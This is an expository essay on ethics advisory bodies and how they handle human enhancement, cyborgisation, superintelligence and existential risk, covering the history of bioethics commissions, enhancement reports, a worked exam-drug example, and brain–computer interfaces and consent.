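# Institutions for advice on superintelligence, human enhancement and existential risk

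## Ethics advisory bodies and the questions now put to them

An ethics advisory body is a group that a government, parliament or foundation appoints to give moral advice on science or technology, with no power to enforce it. Some are permanent, and others dissolve after a single report. A bioethics commission is an ethics advisory body, usually national, for medicine and the life sciences. The United States created one in 1974, and France set up the first in Europe in 1983. Since then, such commissions have spent much of their time on questions about hospitals and laboratories, such as who may experiment on whom, when a patient counts as dead, and what researchers may do with embryos. Politicians and scholars now also ask them about altering healthy people, joining bodies to machines, AI systems more capable than any person, and technologies that could end humanity.

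### Four terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, engineers, negotiators and military planners at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it is better than humans only at chess.

Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve the traits or abilities of healthy people, rather than to treat illness. The same drug can serve either purpose, depending on the condition of the person taking it. For example, a prescription stimulant is a treatment for a child with an attention disorder but an enhancement for a student with no disorder who takes it to study for longer.

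Cyborgisation is the lasting integration of devices into a human body so that they take part in its functions. A familiar example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Cyborgisation and enhancement need separate names because a deaf person who receives the implant is being treated rather than enhanced, while the student with the pill is enhanced without any device in his body.

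An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition covers an engineered virus that killed everyone, as well as a collapse that left survivors who could never rebuild. It does not cover a war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to recover.

### How an advisory body works

President Barack Obama set up the most recent American commission by an order of November 2009 (Federal Register, 2009). He chose up to thirteen members from bioethics, science, medicine, engineering, law, philosophy, theology and related fields, and named the chair and vice chair. Members served two-year terms without pay.

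The order also contained the commission's mandate, meaning the written task and powers a body receives from whoever creates it. Obama asked for advice on bioethical issues arising from advances in biomedicine "and related areas of science and technology", and listed neuroscience and robotics among the possible subjects. He explicitly ruled out having the commission review or approve specific projects.

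The chair set the agenda within the commission's mandate, and federal agencies and members of the public could suggest topics. The commission had to consider how significant an issue was, how badly the government needed guidance on it, how it related to the federal aim of advancing science, and whether another body was already dealing with it.

The commission then gathered evidence. It could hold hearings, pay for papers and do its own research, and agencies had to supply information when the chair asked. Practice elsewhere is similar, though less open to the public. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) found that 77 of the 87 committees in its sample took expert technical advice and 58 heard stakeholders, but only 29 consulted the public.

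Of the 79 committees in that survey with a secretariat, 56 had it draft the opinions and reports. Forty-five of the 87 committees settled on a text by consensus alone, nine by voting alone and 31 by some mixture of the two. A committee that needs consensus has a reason to leave out whatever its members cannot agree on. The U.S. Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), a bill for a new American commission, deals with this by letting individual members attach dissenting views to an annual report.

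The last step, the government's response, is the least certain. Obama's order did not require anyone to answer a report. Officials could turn a recommendation into a rule, fund what it proposed, or ignore it. The commission's survival also depended on the government's goodwill, since it would expire after two years unless the President extended it, as Obama did more than once.

### From the Belmont Report to a worldwide network

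The biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter brought the word "bioethics" into use around 1970 for an ethics of human survival, but its meaning soon narrowed to the ethics of medicine and medical research. The scandal over the Tuskegee study did much to establish that focus. American public health researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. After the story came out, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research.

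The National Commission wrote ten reports in four years. The best known, the Belmont Report of 1978, rests on three principles: respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires a favourable balance of benefit and harm; and justice in choosing who bears the burdens of research. In *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues trace the present American system for overseeing research on people to the Commission's work. Congress had also asked the Commission for a comprehensive study of the ethical, social and legal implications of advances in biomedical and behavioural technology, so its original mandate extended beyond the scandal that led to its creation.

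Montgomery (2016), in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, recounts how medical witnesses told Congress that outsiders were not competent to judge their work and hinted that the hearings were wasting their time. Their resistance frustrated politicians, who created commissions on which doctors were a minority.

Four more commissions followed. The first, a President's Commission (1980–83), was also created by Congress and wrote on the definition of death, the ending of life-sustaining treatment and the genetic engineering of human beings. Congress then tried to maintain its own committee, under a board of six senators and six representatives divided evenly between the parties. Between 1988 and 1990 the board could not agree on how to fill one vacancy, and the committee's work stopped. From 1996, Presidents appointed the commissions. Bill Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1996–2001)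 reported on cloning and stem cells. George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics (2001–09) considered human enhancement, among other subjects. Barack Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2009–17) completed ten projects, on subjects from synthetic biology to Ebola. None of the three lasted long after the President who appointed it left office.

Britain took a different approach. According to Montgomery, the medical profession led on ethical oversight instead of having it imposed, and the state preferred specialist institutions, such as the fertility regulator that grew out of the Warnock Committee's 1984 report. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, established in 1991, is the nearest British equivalent of a national commission, but it is not a government body. Its terms of reference are to identify ethical questions raised by recent biological and medical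 research "in order to respond to, and to anticipate, public concern".

In the same year the European Commission appointed the advisers who are now the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has had an International Bioethics Committee since 1993, and in 2005 its member states adopted a declaration calling for "independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist" ethics committees. *International Capacity‐Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees* (Gefenas and Lukaseviciene, 2017) lists eighteen countries that established a committee through UNESCO's assistance project, from Côte d'Ivoire in 2002 to Comoros in 2015. Attendance at the global summit of such bodies grew from eighteen countries at the first, in 1996, to a hundred in 2016.

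Parliamentary technology-assessment offices have separate origins from ethics advisory bodies. They explain to legislators what a technology can do, what it may cost and which policies are available. The US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The British Parliament has had the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. These offices cover some ethical questions, but legislators consult them mainly for facts and policy options.

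### Four tasks

"Ethical oversight" involves at least four jobs, though people often speak of it as one. Suppose a company wants to sell healthy adults a brain implant that sharpens memory, and a government is considering how to respond. Somebody has to clarify the values at stake, such as whether forgetting has any worth, whether workers could refuse the implant once their colleagues had it, and what would be unfair about a world where only the rich remember well. Somebody has to assess the facts, such as how often the surgery causes infection and how long the device works. The people affected by the decision need a voice, including those who would never buy the implant. And somebody has to decide whether to permit the implant, forbid it or attach conditions.

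| Body | Main task | What it usually leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics commission | Clarifying values | The decision, and most of the primary science |
| Technology-assessment office | Assessing facts and policy options | Moral recommendations and the decision |
| Scientific assessment panel, such as the climate panel IPCC | Assessing facts for many governments | Policy choices |
| Citizens' assembly, whose members come in by lot | Representing people | The final decision |
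| Research ethics committee | Deciding on single research projects | The principles it applies |
| Licensing authority | Deciding what may go ahead | The law that sets its limits |
| Parliament | Deciding, and representing voters | Detailed evidence and analysis |

Despite their name, research ethics committees rarely engage in ethical reflection, according to Montgomery; they check that a study complies with principles that others have settled. Bioethics commissions do reflect on ethical questions, but they have a weak claim to represent anyone. In a survey by Köhler and colleagues, the median committee had fifteen members, six of them women; 85 of the 87 committees included someone from medicine and 72 an ethicist or philosopher. Such a membership provides expertise but is a poor sample of the population. Some critics doubt that moral expertise exists. If they are right, appointing ethicists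 needs a different justification, perhaps that philosophers are good at exposing bad arguments, which is roughly why Köhler and colleagues want at least one on each committee.

The tasks can also require different members. Montgomery thinks the British fertility regulator can legitimately exclude people who oppose embryo research on principle from its licensing committee, because the committee exists to apply the law and they might undermine it. A body meant to clarify values would fail at that task if it excluded them.

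### What researchers found when they asked the committees

Two studies give some idea of how national committees perform. The earlier one comes from SATORI, a project funded by the European Commission that compared ethics assessment in ten countries of the European Union, the United States and China. To study national ethics committees, SATORI interviewed representatives of the Nuffield Council, Obama's Presidential Commission and several European bodies, including those of France, Germany, Denmark and Serbia. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene report that the committees had trouble reaching the public, had given little attention to new technologies and their effects, and raised expectations they could not meet. Critics faulted the committees' reports for having no measurable impact, not being ready to implement, or failing to settle the problem. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene call these impossible standards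 for bodies that have no legal force and deal with questions that often lack a clear answer.

The finding on new technologies comes from only a small set of mostly wealthy countries, and it fits at least one of the bodies badly, since the Presidential Commission published on synthetic biology as early as 2010. It agrees better with SATORI's broader findings. CORDIS's *Great difference in ethics assessment of scientific disciplines*, a notice from the European Union's research-results service, names the medical sciences as the only ones that ethics assessment strongly governs. If so, a technology developed outside medicine may never reach an ethics committee.

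In a larger study, Köhler and colleagues sent an online questionnaire in English to 146 national ethics committees in January and February 2018. Representatives of 87 committees replied, from 84 countries at every level of income. Almost a quarter (21 of 87) had made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017. The median number of reports, opinions or recommendations issued was two. Committees had a median of two full-time-equivalent staff and thought they needed a median of four. Governments appointed the members of 61 committees and provided funding to 56. Only 35 committees expressed no concern about their independence.

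These figures are self-reported and cover a single year. Committees without staff are probably over-represented among the 59 that did not respond, so the true figures for output could be lower. On the other hand, some bodies called national ethics committees mainly review research projects, and fifteen respondents gave fees for such reviews as their first source of funding. A few of the committees that issued no recommendations may have been doing this work instead. A count of documents also doesn't measure the quality of advice, since the Belmont Report would count as only one. The survey does establish that a typical national committee is small, short of staff and close to the government it advises.

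### The United States in late 2026

The United States, where such commissions began, almost certainly has no national bioethics commission in late 2026. Five years after the last one ended, Wolf and colleagues, in a working group convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences, noted that it had not been replaced and that no American commission had ever examined the use of AI in medicine. They asked the Biden administration to appoint a new one. In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, were still pointing to the lack of an institution. The government "lacks an institution" for the deeper ethical questions that AI raises, according to the summary of their bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026).

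They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. To take effect, the bill would have to pass both chambers and be signed by the President. The appointing officials would then have up to 180 days to name the members.

The proposed United States Commission on Human Dignity would have seventeen members. The President would choose five, and congressional leaders and committees would choose the other twelve, six on each party's recommendation. Vacancies would not affect the commission's powers, a useful precaution after what happened in 1990. It would study robotics, AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and emerging clinical technologies, with a budget of $2 million a year, and would close in October 2032. It could not issue regulations or compel anyone to do anything. The U.S. Senate bill would require members to "defend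 the inherent dignity of the human person", whom it defines as unique and embodied, whereas Obama told his commission to examine diverse perspectives. The bill's wording would therefore settle part of the argument about cyborgisation before the commission began its work.

Other legislators want a body that makes decisions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

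### The inadequacy claim

Proposals for new institutions often rest on the claim that bioethics commissions have problems beyond a lack of money and staff. On this view, their founders designed them to deal with patients, consent and reversible choices. A patient or research subject is a living, identifiable person, and consent works because that person can understand an offer and refuse it. Most decisions in medicine can also be corrected. A researcher can stop a trial, a hospital can change its policy, and a parliament can amend a law that has turned out badly.

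On this argument, the new questions are different. Enhancement is for people who are not ill, so the aim of restoring health gives no guidance on how far to go. A device or an AI system that becomes part of someone's mind may alter the judgement that person used in agreeing to it. Superintelligence and existential risk would affect billions of people, perhaps most of them not yet born, whom no researcher can ask for permission. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. If this is right, a commission could have ample funds, able members and full independence and still be the wrong institution for these questions.

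## Human enhancement and cyborgisation before existing ethics bodies

Ethics advisory bodies have been writing about enhancement since at least 2003, so part of the inadequacy claim can be compared with their reports. Most of these reports start from the distinction between treating the sick and improving the healthy, which doctors and insurers already use.

### Where therapy stops

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), by the President's Council on Bioethics, draws the usual line between therapy and enhancement. Therapy treats people with known diseases, disabilities or impairments and tries to restore them to a normal state of health and fitness. Enhancement alters the normal workings of body or mind to raise a person's native capacities. This wording contains two tests: whether the person starts out ill and whether she ends up above normal. Insulin for a diabetic is therapy on both tests and steroids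 for a healthy sprinter are enhancement on both, but the hard cases are those where the tests give different results.

The distinction between therapy and enhancement is more exact when applied to changes in a particular function, such as hearing, than to whole people or products. A change is therapy to the extent that it raises a function from below the normal range towards it, and enhancement to the extent that it raises a function that was already normal.

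Vaccination is hard to classify as either treatment or enhancement. It doesn't treat an illness, since the child is healthy, but it gives her immune system an ability that an unvaccinated child's lacks. On a literal reading, that is enhancement. In *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body* (2005), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies took roughly this view of a device that made people resistant to HIV, which it listed as an enhancement and allowed. Coenen and colleagues, in *Human Enhancement* (2009), a study for the European Parliament, counted preventive measures as non-enhancing. Vaccination is acceptable under both classifications, so the label doesn't determine whether it is permitted. One could add a third category, prevention, for measures that keep a healthy person healthy, but it would be hard to keep that category narrow. A drug that slowed ageing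 would prevent many diseases of old age, but it would also extend life beyond what is now normal.

Suppose a deaf woman receives a cochlear implant that gives her ordinary hearing, and a later software update lets her hear pitches too high for any human ear. Under the exact version, the surgery was therapy and the update is enhancement, although the device is the same. An insurer could apply that distinction, but its baseline is a more serious problem. Many deaf people who sign do not regard deafness as a defect, and someone who rejects ordinary hearing as the baseline will not accept that the surgery was therapy. The European Group on Ethics observed that the drive to give deaf children implants promotes a particular view of "normality" and neglects psychological and linguistic questions.

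A prosthesis that outperforms a natural leg raises a different difficulty, because a leg does many things. A running blade might be better than a natural leg over 400 metres but worse for standing still or climbing a ladder. Its wearer would be enhanced for sprinting but impaired for climbing, so he couldn't be classed overall as one or the other. Probably nobody needs an overall classification, because an athletics federation has to know how the blade performs over 400 metres, while a disability office has to know how well he can climb a ladder. Coenen and colleagues called treatments that do more than restore a lost ability "therapeutic enhancements".

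Even the exact version of the distinction between therapy and enhancement depends on a normal range, which is often contested. The President's Council on Bioethics asked whether growth hormone is therapy for a boy with genetic dwarfism but not for one who is just short and unhappy about it. If doctors bring short boys up to the average, boys who were average become relatively short and can cite the precedent to seek treatment too. Mental traits are even harder to classify, since no sharp boundary separates extreme shyness from social anxiety disorder. Under the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, almost any enhancement that makes someone happier counts as therapy.

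The Council also doubted that classifying an intervention as treatment or enhancement would settle whether it is morally acceptable. It did not object to a drug merely because people take it to satisfy a wish, such as to concentrate better. It also thought that restoring a sixty-year-old man so that he can go on playing professional ice hockey might be a dubious use of medicine. The distinction is still useful for deciding who pays and what doctors owe their patients, but much less useful for deciding what to permit.

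### What the bodies advised

George W. Bush told the President's Council on Bioethics to inquire into the human and moral significance of biomedical technology but let it choose its own subjects, and it chose to report on enhancement. Its seventeen members, under the physician Leon Kass, discussed the topic in twenty-two public sessions of ninety minutes each. They organised the report around what people want (better children, superior performance, ageless bodies, happy souls) because people can pursue the same wish with a gene test, a pill or an implant.

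*Beyond Therapy*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, offers reflections as its conclusions and notes a few disagreements in the text. The council expressly declined to condemn biotechnology or the pursuit of excellence. It discussed safety, fairness, access and freedom before turning to what it considered the deeper worries, such as whether an achievement still belongs to an athlete if it owed much to a drug. The report proposed no law or new regulator, so officials had little to accept or reject. Kass said he hoped to move the subject out of a narrow circle of professionals and into public debate, but it is difficult to measure whether that happened.

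The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, also chose its own subject. Its March 2005 opinion on implants that use information and communication technology (ICT) comes closest of these documents to discussing cyborgisation. Some of the implants it describes were already on sale. The VeriChip, an identification tag the size of a grain of rice placed under the skin of the upper arm, let guests at a beach club in Spain and the Netherlands order and pay for drinks.

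Unlike the Americans, the European Group on Ethics specified which uses of implants should be allowed and which should be banned. It wanted people to have access to enhancing implants only to bring children or adults into the normal range, if they wish it and consent, or to improve their health prospects. It called for bans on implants used to change identity, memory or the perception of oneself and others, to dominate other people, to coerce those without implants, or as a basis for "cyber-racism". It also wanted efforts to prevent implants from creating a two-class society.

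These rules depend on a distinction between treatment and enhancement that is difficult to draw. The group conceded in a footnote that "normal" is not a precise concept. The proposed ban on changing memory also has to be read as covering only enhancement, because otherwise it would prohibit the artificial hippocampus, a memory chip that the group itself described as a promising aid for people with brain damage from strokes or Alzheimer's disease. Applying the ban therefore requires deciding whether a device repairs memory or improves it.

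The group found that existing legislation did not explicitly cover non-medical implants, and asked the Commission to start work on new laws. Two months later the Commission renewed the group's mandate for four years and let it continue to take up subjects on its own initiative, according to Times Higher Education's *European Group on Ethics has mandate renewed* (2005). The legislation that eventually followed was narrower. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers some products without a medical purpose, including certain brain stimulators, but it deals with their safety and performance and has no rule against enhancing oneself to dominate others.

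The next request came from the European Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which commissioned the study by Coenen and colleagues from a group of technology-assessment institutes. Coenen and colleagues considered three approaches to enhancement viable for the European Union, one broadly favourable, one broadly restrictive and one case by case. They also proposed a temporary European body to work out a common normative framework before the Union settled its policies. The Union does not appear to have created this body.

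Later European work targeted laboratories. SIENNA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of new technologies, produced guidelines for people who develop enhancements, which Erden and Brey described in *Science* in 2022. The guidelines cover equality, justice, and the user's well-being and consent. They are voluntary, so they constrain a company only if a funder, a review committee or the company itself adopts them.

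### The argument that these bodies are unsuited

Critics can grant that all this work was competent and still think the institutions are the wrong kind. They argue that bioethics is concerned with the risk to one user and whether that user consents, while the main effects of enhancement fall on competitors, on society as a whole, and on descendants who inherit the change. If both claims are true, a body could judge every application correctly and the combined effect of its approvals could still be something nobody had agreed to.

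Suppose 100 candidates sit an examination and score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each place higher in the ranking is worth €200 to a candidate, because employers look only at the ranking. A drug adds ten and a half points to anyone's score. Its price and the poor sleep it causes together amount to a loss of €1,000 for each person who takes it, and it has no other effects.

The candidate in 50th place has 51 points. If she alone takes the drug, she scores 61.5 and rises to 40th place. The higher rank is worth €2,000 more to her and the drug costs €1,000, so she is €1,000 better off, while the ten people she overtakes lose €200 each. If everyone else takes the drug and she refuses, ten people overtake her and she drops to 60th. If all 100 take it, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

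| Who takes the drug | Her rank | Effect of rank | Cost of drug | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50th | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Only she does | 40th | +€2,000 | −€1,000 | +€1,000 |
| Everyone except her | 60th | −€2,000 | €0 | −€2,000 |
| All 100 | 50th | €0 | −€1,000 | −€1,000 |

She does better by taking the drug whether all the others refuse it or all of them take it, and the same is true of everyone who is not close to the top or bottom of the list. When all 100 take it, the group has spent €100,000 and the ranking is unchanged. A committee that saw the applications one at a time would approve each of them, because it would find a competent adult, a modest risk and a real benefit.

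The trap depends on the numbers. Let *c* be the cost of the drug, *p* the value of the places a user gains by taking it alone, and *b* any benefit she keeps however many others take it. She has a reason to take it if *b* + *p* is greater than *c*. Universal use leaves everyone worse off if *b* is less than *c*. Both conditions hold when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *p*.

In the example, *b* is zero, *c* is €1,000 and *p* is €2,000. If the drug also improved people's performance in their later jobs, by an amount worth €1,500 to each of them, *b* would exceed *c* and universal use would leave each candidate €500 better off. Much of the disagreement about cognitive enhancement is about the size of *b*, with enthusiasts thinking of drugs that help people cure diseases and critics thinking of drugs that help them get into law school.

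The second premise is therefore true of some enhancements, such as drugs for examinations and sport, but not of others, such as better immunity, which is worth having even if everyone has it and also protects other people. Even fewer enhancements are heritable, since genetic changes to embryos pass to descendants but implants do not.

Individual choices can also cause collective harm when people are not competing. If enough parents choose to have boys, the sex ratio of the whole society shifts. The President's Council on Bioethics gave the example of a treatment that adds three healthy decades to a life. It would be hard to object to any one person taking it, but if nearly everyone did, the harm to society could outweigh the benefits to individuals. The Council called this a "Tragedy of the Commons", the economists' term for what happens when individuals ruin a shared resource by each using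 it sensibly.

### Two replies

The first premise describes research ethics committees fairly well and comes close to describing the agencies that approve medicines. It describes the advisory bodies poorly, because they approve no applications and did write about collective effects. Besides its example of the commons, the President's Council pointed out that if most children took memory drugs, a parent who refused might look neglectful. It added that a football player without steroids risks injury if everyone he faces is on them. It also worried about a biologically improved "aristocracy".

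The European Group on Ethics also held that consent to an implant is necessary but not sufficient. It cited a case in which the European Court of Justice let German authorities prohibit a commercial game of simulated killing, even though the players had agreed to take part, and inferred that dignity can limit what people may choose for themselves. Some may dislike that conclusion, since the group admitted that people also invoke dignity to impose their own values on others. But the group did consider more than the individual user's risk and consent.

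These bodies discussed the problem but did little to deal with it. The European Group asked for "efforts" against a two-class society without specifying who should make them or what they should involve. The Council thought that distribution mattered but was secondary, and mocked people who complain that the poor will miss out on something dehumanising: "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" The joke has a serious point, but it doesn't address the case of the 100 candidates, who may all agree that the drug is bad for them and take it anyway.

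The President's Council on Bioethics also accepted that society would have to handle the technologies "piecemeal" in practice, and asked only that the public try to understand them as a whole. The critics' argument is strongest here, because the bodies with power were deciding one case at a time, and only bodies with no power over the total effect considered it.

The other reply is that ordinary regulation already handles some collective effects, because it sometimes sets general rules instead of deciding single cases. Sports federations ban a substance for every competitor. In the example, an examination board that prohibited the drug and could detect it would return all 100 candidates to the first row of the table and save them €100,000. General rules also exist for heritable changes. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which binds only the countries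 that have ratified it, forbids changes to the genome that are meant to pass to descendants. It also forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease.

Such rules need an authority over everyone in the contest and a way of catching cheats. The Olympic authorities have that power, but the Council noted that athletes and their pharmacists keep finding ways to avoid being caught. A labour market has no equivalent of an examination board, although a government could take on that role for a single profession. Rules between countries are harder to establish, because a state that forbids an enhancement may find that its rivals adopt it. The reply therefore refutes the claim that regulators can only think about individuals, but many contests still have no authority to enforce such rules. Proposals for a dedicated licensing agency often start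 from this problem.

### Speculation in the journals

Another complaint is that ethicists spend their time on enhancements that do not exist. The best quantitative evidence comes from Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025), in *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*. They began with 19,488 texts published in seven leading bioethics journals between 1971 and early 2021. They used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary into 91 topics, drew 1,360 papers on enhancement and related subjects from five of these, and examined which works those papers cited.

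Almost half of the enhancement papers' 10,946 citations to indexed journals went to journals of natural science, medicine or engineering, but a sample suggests that only about a fifth of these engage with a particular finding in biology or medicine. Żuradzki and colleagues read a random sample of 100 cited items from those journals and found that 41 were not empirical, since scientific journals also print ethical commentary, often by bioethicists. The enhancement papers used 40 of the other 59 as evidence for a specific empirical claim, and only 20 of those claims were about bioscience rather than, for example, social attitudes.

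The empirical paper cited most often by the 1,360 papers, with 18 citations, reported the first use of CRISPR, a gene-editing method, on human embryos. An ethics article by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, which argued that parents should select the best children, received 80. In the topic on enhancement proper, none of the most prominent papers dealt with an existing technology. The three researchers conclude that much of the debate shows "science-fictional habits of mind", a phrase they take from a literary scholar.

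The study supports that conclusion for academic journals, with some reservations. One researcher classified how the citations were used, consulting a colleague on eight doubtful ones, and another reader might have classified some differently. The set of 1,360 is broader than "enhancement" suggests, since it includes papers on reviving extinct animals and on what parents owe their children. Citations are also an imperfect sign of knowledge, since an ethicist who understands gene editing may still cite mostly other ethicists when answering an ethical question.

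The study did not examine advisory bodies, so its result may not apply to them. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics wrote that genetically engineered "designer babies" were not imminent, and it devoted much of its attention to stimulants and antidepressants that people were already taking. The European Group on Ethics discussed chips already on sale, but it also repeated a prediction by computer scientists that neural interfaces to enhance memory and allow silent communication would arrive within twenty years. That period has passed, and healthy people still cannot buy such an interface.

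Some speculation is unavoidable, because the collective effects of an enhancement appear only once many people use it, and by then a ban may be hard to enforce. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) distinguishes speculative ethics from anticipatory ethics. Speculative ethics uses invented "what if" cases to test a principle, without claiming that they will happen. Anticipatory ethics starts from the state of the science, involves specialists and the people affected, and works out several plausible futures to influence which comes about. The example of the 100 candidates is speculative, so it shows that a trap is possible but not whether any real drug creates one.

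Rueda defends both, but thinks the anticipatory kind usually serves practical decisions better. A far-fetched case can mislead a panel that has to advise on next year's rules. He repeats the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about arguments that open with "if this becomes possible" and end by treating it as a present emergency. Some people would rather ethicists worked on current problems. Rueda answers that a problem's size matters more than its date, so a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer in a year. That is right but incomplete, because an uncertain harm should count for less than a certain one of the same size, and ethicists' time is limited. An advisory body asked about the examination drug would do best to find out first how it affects scores and sleep, and whether the people who take it do their jobs any better five years later.

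## AI integrated into the mind

If a drug raises a student's exam score without changing what she cares about, she can decide afterwards whether it was worth the money. An AI system that takes part in someone's thinking may be harder to assess, because it can affect the judgement they would use to assess it. How serious this is depends on how closely the person and the system are joined.

### Tool, extended mind and implant

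Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine's side effects is using a tool. She can believe the answer, check it or ignore it. She may still use the tool badly, and a council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, worries about people letting chatbots think for them.

Some people rely on an object so heavily that it arguably counts as part of their thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this idea in "The Extended Mind" (1998) with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He always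 has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically, and he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether this past acceptance is necessary for an entry to count as a belief.

An AI assistant that stores a person's notes and appointments could meet all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of that person's mind. A chatbot's new answers meet three at most, since the user has never accepted them before. Critics reply that constant use of an object doesn't make it part of a mind. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, a company that rewrites such an assistant overnight has also interfered with its user's memory.

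The closest integration is an implant whose learning software helps form perceptions or choices. It would be a kind of brain-computer interface, a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. It differs from Otto's notebook more because the user cannot inspect what it contributes than because it is inside the skull. Otto can reread an entry and doubt it, whereas a woman whose implant made a stranger's face look threatening would just see a threatening face.

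### How a learning interface works

One of the best-documented brain–computer interfaces turns a 45-year-old man's attempts to speak into text (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*). He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand.

Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the firing of individual neurons and the electrical activity around them. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these signals into a probability for each phoneme, or unit of speech sound. A language model then combines these probabilities with estimates of which words tend to follow one another in English, and selects the most likely sequence from a vocabulary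 of more than 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them by moving his eyes or a cursor, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud. Because neural signals drift slowly, the software recalibrates itself in the background.

In its simplest form, this kind of decoder chooses the words *W* that maximise

P(*S* | *W*) × P(*W*),

where *S* stands for the recorded signals. The first term measures how well the signals fit the words, and the second how likely the words are before anyone looks at the signals.

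Suppose a hospital patient tries to say "I want to go on", meaning with her treatment. Her signals fit "on" better than "home", by 0.6 to 0.4. The language model assigns 0.75 to "home" and 0.25 to "on", because "home" is more common after "I want to go". Multiplying the two scores for each word gives 0.15 for "on" and 0.30 for "home", so the screen shows "I want to go home".

An engineer could still find out how the language model changed this sentence by running the decoder without the model, which would produce "on". But asking what percentage of "home" came from the patient makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width, because in both cases two terms are multiplied.

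Even the engineer's test is less informative after months of use, because the user and the decoder have adapted to each other. The man with ALS began by trying to voice his words and later switched to mouthing them silently, which tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes another system that produces a voice within ten milliseconds, so its user can hear the result and adjust while still trying to speak. If a decoder also learns from sentences that its user was too tired to correct, a mistaken "home" becomes more likely next time. After such adaptation, switching off the software would not show how the user would have spoken without it, since he developed his way of speaking by using it.

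Sentences with errors can also read fluently. The man rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct from the start, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. One mostly correct sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and a listener can't tell which of those words he meant. But he can see the text and reject it, so his implant is more like Otto's notebook than like software that shapes a perception before its user is aware of it.

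### Human trials in 2026

The trial is an impressive demonstration of the interface's usefulness. In nearly two years the man used it at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. His carers still had to connect the equipment, which took about twenty minutes a day and involved wires that pass through his skin.

Interfaces for movement have made similar progress. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) report that a participant in California used a brain-controlled cursor to drive a Ford remotely on a closed test site in Michigan. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) review the field in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* and describe a link between brain and spine that let a paralysed man walk and climb stairs. They warn that much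 of the evidence comes from single participants or very small groups. Such evidence shows that a result is possible, but not how often other patients would get it. In 2025, American regulators cleared a surface implant from Precision Neuroscience, but only for up to thirty days in the body.

Most of these devices read from the brain, but those that write to it raise harder questions about judgement. Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes to regions far below the surface, and doctors have used it for decades to treat Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulators deliver the same stimulation all day, while adaptive ones measure a pattern of brain activity linked to the symptoms and adjust the current as it changes. According to Mavrych and colleagues, researchers are extending the adaptive method to depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder, although the antidepressant results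 come from early studies without placebo controls. Adaptive stimulators come closest to software that helps form moods and choices, but they are still treatments for illness and far from a general-purpose AI system inside a healthy mind.

### The changed judge

An implant that affects mood or preference can undermine consent even if its user remains competent and nobody lies to her.

Suppose Anna has an implant that treats her depression by stimulating her brain when it detects the start of an episode. In January the manufacturer offers a feature that would also smooth out ordinary low moods. She refuses, because she wants to be sad when there is something to be sad about. In March an update changes the implant's pattern of stimulation, and she becomes more cheerful and minds interference less. In June the manufacturer offers the feature again and she welcomes it. Both times she understands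 the offer, weighs it and gives a clear answer, so she would pass an ordinary test of mental capacity. Which answer should an ethics body tell the manufacturer to respect?

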